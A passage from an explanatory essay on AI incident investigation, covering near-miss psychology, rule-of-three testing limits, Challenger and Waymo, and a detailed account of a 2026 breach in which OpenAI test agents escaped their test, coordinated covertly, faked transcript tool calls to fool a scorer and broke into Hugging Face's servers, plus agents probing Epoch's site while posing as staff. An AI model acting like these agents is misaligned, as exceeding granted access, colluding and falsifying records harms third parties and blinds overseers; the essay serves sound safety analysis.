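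The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had left behind. Later agents found and used them, so some of the ten runs may be a single event that spread. A mistake in the task instructions also led agents in some runs to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the challenge within its intended limits. For both reasons, the 122 runs provide less information than 122 separate trials would, and the real uncertainty is wider than the calculated range.

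None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic and OpenAI both said so, Business Standard reports, and they are right, though they have an obvious interest in saying it. Their customers cannot buy these models in the configuration that AISI tested. Restoring the filters and restricting the network would presumably lower the rate, but the test did not measure by how much. Ordinary use also involves vastly more tasks. If only 1 task in 100,000 went wrong this way, a developer whose agents handled a million tasks a day would have ten such events daily. AISI's test shows that the behaviour is possible, and that is enough reason to look for it elsewhere.

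### What a clean record proves

The five models that did nothing wrong in 44 runs may be safer than the other two, but 44 clean runs are weak evidence of that. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. When *p* is small, that rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use 3/*n* as an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence.

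For 44 clean runs the bound is about 7%, more than double the rate AISI observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. So the test can't show that the five models are safer than Sol, even taken as one group. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about nine. A model with nine clean runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 28%, above the 21% observed for Mythos 5.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. A barrier that has not been needed can be broken for years while everything appears to run normally. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) reports that 90 precursors over a decade involved faulty equipment or other weakened conditions. In 26% of them, the fault had existed for at least ten years. An operator who took those quiet years as evidence that the equipment worked would have been wrong. The pharmacy would make the same error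 if it counted the agent's reports of success as clean trials without reading the logs.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

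Testing whether self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers takes fewer miles if nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to keep driving until it had been involved in nearly 100 deaths, because random variation would make an estimate based on fewer deaths too imprecise. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, this would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for a fleet of 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show how safe the cars were before they went on sale. But if the cars are already safer than human drivers, waiting leads to deaths they could have prevented.

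Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. These rates include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With so few crashes the true rate is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be above 0.03 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate.

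The comparison works because serious injuries are much more common than deaths. At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few to show a clear difference. Waymo's main tables combine deaths with serious injuries, so those tables alone do not show whether the cars prevent deaths.

The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, which its table lists as a 100% reduction, but they had driven only 8.6 million miles there. The rule of three puts the upper bound on their serious-crash rate at 0.35 per million miles, higher than the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash.

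Waymo collected and analysed these data itself, but it takes its crash counts from reports that American regulators require, and it publishes the details so that other researchers can check them. The human figures probably leave out more crashes than Waymo's do, since people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this when it compares injuries of all kinds, but not when it compares serious ones, so the second comparison may make human drivers look safer than they are.

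The record is also limited to certain roads. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Hundreds of millions of miles on such roads are good evidence of how safely the cars will drive there, but not of how safely they would drive on a mountain road in snow.

### Where testing runs out

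For some systems even a record like Waymo's would be far too short. Regulators expect an airliner's flight-control system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a 1993 paper by software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, examined whether anyone could demonstrate such a figure for software.

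Suppose that a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, on standard assumptions, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A year of testing without a failure therefore justifies only even odds of a second year without one. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would have to test the program for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, or more than a century if they tested a thousand copies at once.

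Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence could make up for the limits of testing. A good development process helps, but nobody knows how to calculate a failure rate from it. Mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Separate teams can write several versions of a program so that the others outvote a faulty one, but the teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, just as one cause can clog three pumps. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could establish such extreme reliability for complex software before it went into use.

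Under their argument, testing can still be enough where people can tolerate more frequent failures. If a company can accept an agent misfiling 1 document in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, with somebody checking each one. If one failure could do catastrophic harm on a large scale, the company may need a failure rate so low that no feasible number of trials could demonstrate it.

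### Starting again after an update

All these calculations assume that the system in use is the one that people tested. Suppose an agent has completed 3,000 tasks without a failure, which puts its failure rate below about 0.1%, and the developer then replaces the underlying model. Strictly, the new agent has completed no tasks. After it completes 100 without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3%, 30 times the old agent's.

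Developers can still rely on some of the evidence from an old version if they have good reason to think the new one is no more likely to fail. This may be easy to show after a small correction to one part of a conventional program. It is much harder for a newly trained model, because developers cannot inspect it and list everything that has changed. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs, while five other models took none on the same kind of task, so a clean record from any of those five would have been a poor guide to how Mythos 5 would behave.

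Greater capability can make an old record misleading in another way. A weaker model may leave outside systems alone because it doesn't know how to do anything to them. Its clean record then gives very little evidence about whether the barriers around it would hold. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Its staff now have to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default.

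## Why organisations notice a warning and carry on

A near miss can make people less careful because it ends well. At Texas City, operators repeatedly let the liquid rise too high during start-ups, and managers did not investigate, apparently because no harm had resulted. Several experiments have since tested how a near miss affects people's judgement of risk.

### A lucky escape looks like a success

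Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, began with a fictional space mission. Its manager was short of time, so he skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors each read one of three endings and then rated him:

- The mission succeeded without any trouble.
- The flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft kept working because the sun happened to be in a favourable position.
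- The flaw caused the same problem, the sun was in an unfavourable position, and the mission failed.

The manager had made the same decisions in every case, and the only difference between the lucky case and the unlucky one was the position of the sun. Participants nevertheless rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated the unlucky manager significantly lower.

A second set of experiments tested what people do after a near miss. Participants steered a simulated rover across Mars and chose whether to drive through a dust storm or wait. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley showed one group an extra paragraph describing near misses. That group felt safer and was more willing to drive through the storm.

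Surviving a risk is sometimes a good reason to worry less. Suppose an engineer doesn't know whether a storm wrecks a rover 1 time in 10 or 4 times in 10, and thinks the two equally likely. Her estimate of the risk is 25%. If the rover survives one storm, her estimate should fall to 22%, and if it survives five, to about 13%. But she should also inspect the rover. If she finds a cracked wheel after the first storm, and such cracks are three times as likely when the true risk is 4 in 10, her estimate should rise to 30%. If she counts the rover's survival but ignores the crack, she will lower her estimate when she should raise it.

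The stakes in the experiments were imaginary. Still, NASA staff judged the mission manager much as students did, so experience with real spacecraft does not seem to protect people from this mistake.

### "It held" and "it almost failed"

Near misses sometimes make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied when this happens in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. They counted an event as a near miss only if the good outcome depended on chance, which excluded a last-minute rescue by an alert operator. Their scenarios included a household threatened by a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks the next time if they saw the earlier near miss as a disaster that had not happened, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened.

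Researchers call a near miss "resilient" when people conclude that the system worked, and "vulnerable" when they conclude that it almost failed. AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, points out that the labels describe how people see an event more than what kind of event it was. One manager may take the pharmacy agent's rejected command as proof that the permission check works, while another sees the same log entry as a lucky escape.

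Some people lean by temperament towards one reading of a near miss. The questionnaire in *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* measures this tendency with ten questions, chosen from 21 that its developers tried on 298 people. The scores helped predict how people would respond to a near miss in a disaster scenario. So the same incident report may alarm one manager and reassure another.

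The research on this subject is less conclusive than AIHA suggests in calling it unequivocal. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that near-losses changed how much insurance people bought and sold when the result also depended on what others did, but found no change in how individuals valued insurance on their own. The effect of a near miss seems to depend on the situation, and a laboratory result can't show how strong that effect is inside a company.

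### Damaged seals on the space shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings in each joint were supposed to keep the gas in, but the cold that morning had made them stiff.

NASA had seen damaged rings for more than four years. The design did not allow for any damage at all.

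- In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas burned away 0.053 inches of a ring. Engineers later worked out that a ring could lose nearly twice that much and still seal.
- In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, engineers found soot where gas had blown past the first ring in a joint.
- In April 1985 gas burned through the first ring of a nozzle joint and damaged the second, which was the backup.
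- In July 1985 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center made the problem a formal bar to launching, and then waived the bar for every flight that followed. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in writing of a catastrophe.
- In August 1985 Thiokol told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying while engineers worked on the joint.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this record for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the pattern she found the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers investigated each instance of damage, found an explanation, calculated that the joint still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. They then compared the next damaged ring with the damage they had already accepted, instead of with a design that allowed none. In Vaughan's account, each step looked reasonable to the people who took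 it, and they followed NASA's procedures throughout without knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticised the calculation of a safety margin. The ring was never supposed to burn, so the burning meant that the joint was not working as its designers intended, and nobody understood it well enough to predict how much worse the damage could get. The engineers had treated each safe return as evidence that the joint would hold, and the burned rubber as a detail to explain. The rover engineer would be making much the same mistake if she ignored the cracked wheel.

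Vaughan's explanation is weakest for the night before the launch. Forecasters expected a hard frost, and Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Managers at Marshall challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, during which one of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After that discussion, Thiokol withdrew its recommendation.

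Charles Perrow objected in a new edition of *Normal Accidents* (1999) that Vaughan's explanation substituted culture for power. In his view, the engineers did not regard the danger as normal, since they argued against the launch, but their superiors wanted to fly and could overrule them. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986, so managers had a reason to resist delay.

The disagreement is largely about whether the managers believed the launch was safe. Vaughan thought they did, and the engineers had made a weak case by NASA's usual standards. The engineers discussed only the flights with damaged rings, and gas had also blown past a ring on one of the warmest flights, at 75°F. The commission later compared all 24 flights and found damage on all four of the coldest and on three of the other 20. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest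 flights would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. This evidence for stopping the launch was already available, but nobody on the call had presented it.

Vaughan explains the years before 1986 better than Perrow does, because Thiokol's own engineers had repeatedly accepted the joint for flight. Perrow's objection is stronger for the night before the launch, when managers used their authority to make the engineers prove that the launch was unsafe instead of asking for proof that it was safe.

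### Four chances before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Many of them were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can find and exploit weaknesses in software. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the breach and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These are the main sources for what its staff saw and decided, but they are the company's own account and don't include the messages in which staff made their decisions.

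In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent taking part in unauthorised exchanges between agents, and also saw cases of unauthorised internet access. OpenAI dates the internet access to 26 May and the team's sighting to about the same time. It doesn't identify the team or say what the team concluded, and it mentions no decision to stop. Stopping would probably have delayed the training of research models that OpenAI did not plan to release.

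On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were exchanging messages and using an internal software service to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Their reasons have not been published. Stopping it would have interrupted a test that no customer depended on and delayed OpenAI's measurement of what its models could do.

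It was a Saturday, which may be one reason why the on-call staff made the decision.

The agents used the internal service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. Responders to an alert on 5 July found that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and withdrew the agents' access. OpenAI then closed the known weaknesses, rebuilt the service, and told its supplier about the flaw. Staff seem to have concluded that the problem was a security hole and that they had now closed it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message exchanges or understand their importance, although another team had seen some of them in May.

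OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, after an interruption of at most three days. A short stop on 27 June would probably have caused a similar delay. Keeping the tests closed until somebody had worked out what the agents had been doing would have taken longer and held up research on several models.

The agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. On 11 July they obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server, and about twelve hours later they were running their own commands there. By the end of 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

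Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On Sunday 19 July an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems started another investigation, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about login details that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The detection delay was about nine days from the first theft of secrets.

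### When the attack took place

Published dates for the attack differ. At first there was little to check them against, and as late as 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given an exact date. Most of the later dates differ because the sources are dating different things.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction. The reconstruction covers 9 to 13 July and includes an opening stage in which the agents worked through other parties' systems. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, traces the first hostile activity to May.

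| Dates in 2026 | What they cover | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents take over two Hugging Face user accounts and send odd files to its servers | The Straits Times |
| 8–13 July | Agents regain internet access and go on to attack Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 9–13 July | All the hostile actions that Hugging Face could recover | Schneier |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's own production systems | OpenAI |

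In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, forum user skybrian quotes another line from the reconstruction, according to which the agents were inside the company's infrastructure for roughly two and a half days. That agrees with OpenAI's dates, which span about 58 hours from the first disclosure of secrets early on 11 July to the last recovered action on the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, uses "earlier this week" for when the company detected and responded to the intrusion, so it doesn't conflict with a weekend start.

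Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered 7 to 13 July because OpenAI set that period. Those dates therefore don't necessarily match the length of the attack.

The sources still disagree on two dates, but neither difference affects the order of the warnings. OpenAI's post lists the rebuilt service under 8 July, while its technical report says the service came online on 6 July. The report is more precise, and the post may be describing how things stood on the 8th. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reproduces a timeline that OpenAI presented at a security conference. That timeline lists the company's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July instead of 17 July.

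### "Could have" and "should have"

In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", and acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the breach. By writing "should have", OpenAI admitted that staff made a mistake, not only that they had an opportunity to act.

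Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher who found the activity of 13 May, told Reuters that catching it could have prevented the much larger breach in July. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the activity a clear warning sign. The researchers found no evidence that the agents broke into Hugging Face in May, and OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. The Straits Times reported, however, that the activity appeared to go beyond what OpenAI had described in August.

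*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no further security measures followed. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

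Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded by calling for OpenAI's management to go (*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Times that the company seemed to have very bad security and sloppy training practices, but that its competitors were not much better.

### Which explanation fits

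Readers of this chronology know how it ends. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know the outcome of an event overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, mostly without noticing, an effect called *hindsight bias*. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, one group had to decide whether a city should take precautions against a flood, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify them. A second group considered similar evidence after learning that the flood had happened, and most thought the city had been negligent.

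Hindsight bias is a stronger reason to soften criticism of the team in late May than of anyone else. OpenAI's accounts don't give the number of similar sightings that didn't lead to a breach, and stopping for each of them might have taken a lot of time. Suppose a stop takes three days of work and a breach loses the developer 60. If a stop always prevents the breach, stopping for every warning saves work on average when more than 1 warning in 20 would otherwise lead to one. The victim's losses should count too, which lowers the threshold.

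The test relied on agents staying isolated, but by 27 June the responders had found them exchanging messages and moving through the network. Their decision therefore looks poor even if we ignore the breach that followed.

Unclear authority may have played some part. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, so the old rules were presumably not clear enough. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasises this. But the on-call staff considered stopping the run, and responders took a whole service offline a week later, so they do not seem to have lacked the power to act. A junior employee on weekend duty may still find it easier to let a colleague's test continue than to interrupt it.

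A bigger organisational problem was that information did not reach the people who needed it. Vaughan used the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organisation's divisions and procedures keep people from seeing the whole of a problem, even when nobody means to hide anything. One OpenAI team had seen the message exchanges in May, but the leaders who handled the incident in July did not know about them. United's warning about the approach to Dulles had reached its own pilots but not those of TWA, a separate company, whereas OpenAI's information failed to pass between people in the same company.

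The evidence for schedule pressure is the executives' reply to the two employees. It resembles what Perrow saw at NASA, where managers with a deadline overruled people who were worried. However, Frenkel and colleagues do not connect the emails with the decision on 27 June, and the on-call staff may never have seen them. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a launch date would have put less direct pressure on its tests. Commercial deadlines may still have mattered, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part in the attack. Pressure from executives could have influenced the decision indirectly, if staff had learned that they needed a very good reason to stop a test.

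Misjudged severity is the explanation that best fits the known decisions. ExploitGym's tasks require agents to attack software, so staff who trace an alert to such a test could easily conclude that the agents are doing their assigned task and going slightly too far. This is a guess about what the responders thought on 27 June, but it would explain why they identified the activity correctly and still let it continue.

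The people who decided to resume on 7 July seem to have read a near miss as evidence that the system had held. Responders had found an intruder, closed the hole and rebuilt the service. They could equally have concluded that the system had almost failed, or had already failed, because no safeguard had stopped the agents. The service had gone down because the agents overloaded it, and if they had sent less traffic, the compromise might have gone unnoticed for longer.

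The on-call staff's messages to each other on 27 June would help to separate these explanations. If they called the alert normal for a hacking test, that would suggest they misjudged its severity, while any mention of a release date would support the critics who blame the schedule. It would also help to know how many similar alerts the staff had dismissed before, and whether they had ever stopped a test because of one.

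## How an AI incident is investigated and fixed

The alert that OpenAI's on-call staff assessed on 27 June came from one run of one test. By September 2026, according to news reports, the company had tens of thousands of cases under review, and it said the work would take months. That estimate is plausible, since 20 people working full time would need about three months to review 20,000 cases if each took half an hour.

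Some transcripts would take far longer than half an hour to read. Those from the Hugging Face attack often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A person reading at an ordinary speed needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens.

### Which cases come first

METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations decide beforehand how to score the severity of control incidents and near misses, but they leave the scores to future work.

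Scoring incidents only by the harm they caused would rank every near miss last. An investigator reviewing the pharmacy agent's 23 mistaken commands should start with the one that only the backup stopped.

Grouping cases by likely cause also saves time. ExploitGym, the paper on the hacking test behind the July attack, estimates that 30–40% of the test's targets cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task, so one flaw in the test may explain many cases. But hasty grouping can hide an occasional case that had a different cause, so somebody should still read a random sample from each group in full.

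### Keeping the evidence

The US agencies want developers to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), copies of the model saved during training, the test environment and the network logs, according to the National Law Review. They also want a record of actions that the system rejected. Such records are easy to discard because the actions had no effect, but the pharmacy incident consisted entirely of a rejected command.

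Logs may be deleted before investigators need them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. A 30-day log would have been deleted long before Anthropic noticed the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May 2026, according to TechRadar.

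MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's May workshop saw a conflict between protecting sensitive information and preserving the prompts and tool records that contain it. The pharmacy's logs, for example, might contain customers' names and medicines. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting logs in the incident report while keeping complete ones for investigators. They also suggest keeping logs longer where agents handle money or have access to users' accounts.

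Containing a dangerous model can also hinder an investigation. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the outside investigators from running the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run it either.

### Records that an agent can change

The July agents learned to falsify their own transcripts by faking tool calls. Greenblatt and his colleagues from METR found such fakes in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

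The agents apparently meant to fool an automated scorer, not people. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, although OpenAI had never switched on such a check. But investigators have to rely on the same transcripts.

Other gaps had more ordinary causes. Resets of the agents' computing environments wiped parts of the record, and the transcripts didn't include times for individual actions. Greenblatt's team estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board they used to coordinate.

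The best protection is a record the agent does not write. The security executive writing in TechRadar recommends treating an agent's account of its own actions as a claim and checking it against the logs of the systems it acted on. The pharmacy agent reported success, but the database server had logged a refusal. In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions that reached its systems. Such logs show what reached a system but seldom why, so investigators also need the agent's transcript.

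### Putting the events in order

Greenblatt's team worked from the transcripts and from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted. The team traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To find out how much they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They also estimated the times of the agents' actions and checked their method against 20 exact times OpenAI retrieved.

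OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen that way can show how an intrusion worked, but they will lead readers to overestimate how many agents took part. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anything.

Three people could not read all this, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team had another agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first summary might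 have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other attackers had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The US agencies now recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check the analysis. In this case, the cross-checking model would have had to come from outside OpenAI and have had no part in the events.

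### From what happened to why

Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation the idea that causes form a chain. They sort the possible causes into three kinds and list the records that investigators need in order to test each. Applied to the pharmacy, their framework looks like this:

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible cause at the pharmacy | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
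| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, the software around the model | Training rewarded finishing the task more than checking it | Training documents, change logs, standing instructions |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | Two databases had nearly the same name, and the agent could reach both | The user's request, permissions, tool records |
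| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent took the live database for the copy | The agent's written reasoning and its actions |

Cognitive errors, in the last row, are closest to the event and the easiest place for an investigator to stop. But system and contextual factors produce these errors. An investigator who concludes only that the agent misread a name leaves both names in place, where the next agent could confuse them too. "Cognitive" here describes observable behaviour and does not imply a humanlike mind.

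The records matter because different causes can produce the same event. In 2025 security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. They therefore could not judge whether the fix was adequate. Copilot's written reasoning might have shown which had happened, though a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

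Investigators can try to repeat the event, but a model may behave differently each time. If the behaviour appears in only 3% of runs, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test, an investigator would need about 100 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the rule of three.

Causes in training are the hardest to establish. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have caused the problem in combination. METR suggests searching the training data for examples of similar misconduct, or retraining the model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. Retraining is the most direct test, but repeating even part of a large model's training can be very expensive.

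Many agents had impossible tasks and could communicate through a shared software store, which partly explains the July attack. But this doesn't explain why agents that recognised the attack as outside their task still joined in. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might partly explain why they did. Greenblatt's team could not test this because the effects of training were outside the agreed scope.

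### Six days at OpenAI

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The seven agreed questions covered the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, so the inquiry could not explain why staff had let the run continue on 27 June.

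OpenAI could also redact anything not already public. The team's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said it had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free credit.

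The investigators' need for OpenAI's cooperation also limited their independence, though less visibly. They wrote that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern had influenced some of their decisions in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their findings and were candid about the pressure. But even honest investigators have a reason to go easy on a developer if they can work only by invitation.

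This inquiry's results are the best argument for fast, partial investigations. The team published on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing the terms. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and sees narrower early ones as a way to give the public basic facts sooner. The inquiry also changed the explanation of the attack. In July The Decoder had described it as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but Greenblatt and his colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. This affects the choice of fix, because hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that were trying to disguise their cheating.

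American air-crash investigators have much stronger powers. They work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the airlines and the FAA. The Board can enter a crash site, take wreckage and records, and compel witnesses to testify. It chooses its own questions, and no airline can redact its conclusions. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a final one a year or more later, so an investigator with strong powers can still release the basic facts quickly. But the Board can only recommend changes, and it relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help.

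A similar body for AI could have required OpenAI to provide the main model, the relevant training data and the on-call staff's messages. It would also need the expertise to investigate AI incidents in depth, which Ezell and colleagues warn regulators may lack. Without that expertise, it would have to rely on the developer's interpretation. The August inquiry was a good preliminary report, but it left open how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's fixes would work. No organisation has the power to produce a final report.

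### Strong and weak fixes

Safety engineers generally rank fixes by how much they depend on somebody doing the right thing every time. Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs use such a scale. They rate warnings, new rules and extra training as weak, removing a confusing resemblance between two items as stronger, and redesigning equipment so that the mistake is impossible as stronger still.

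The pharmacy could tell its agent to check the database's name before deleting anything. If that halved the 23 mistaken commands a year, the remaining barriers would still have to stop 11 or 12. Renaming the databases would probably prevent more of these commands and also help the administrator and the employee. The strongest fix is to give the agent an account that can't reach the live database, which protects the prescriptions even when the agent issues a mistaken command.

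Rules are even weaker if the agent understands but ignores them. OpenAI's instructions restricted the July agents to one specified weakness in the target software. The agents discussed that restriction at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. Instructions are still worth writing because doing so takes little effort and some agents will follow them. NIST, NSA and CISA include clear limits on the task among their recommended controls.

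Strong fixes often limit the useful work an agent can do. An agent without access to the live database cannot do useful work there, and one without internet access cannot download tools during a test. Developers may also be unable to remove a cause that lies in the model's training, because they don't know exactly what it is. They then have to rely on barriers and assume that a capable agent will look for a way past them.

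### A website that agents kept reaching

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs was testing whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test that the research organisation Epoch AI runs, and repeatedly told them never to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrators' login details and confidential test records.

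Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory Labs reread the transcripts, discovered what had happened, and told Epoch the next morning.

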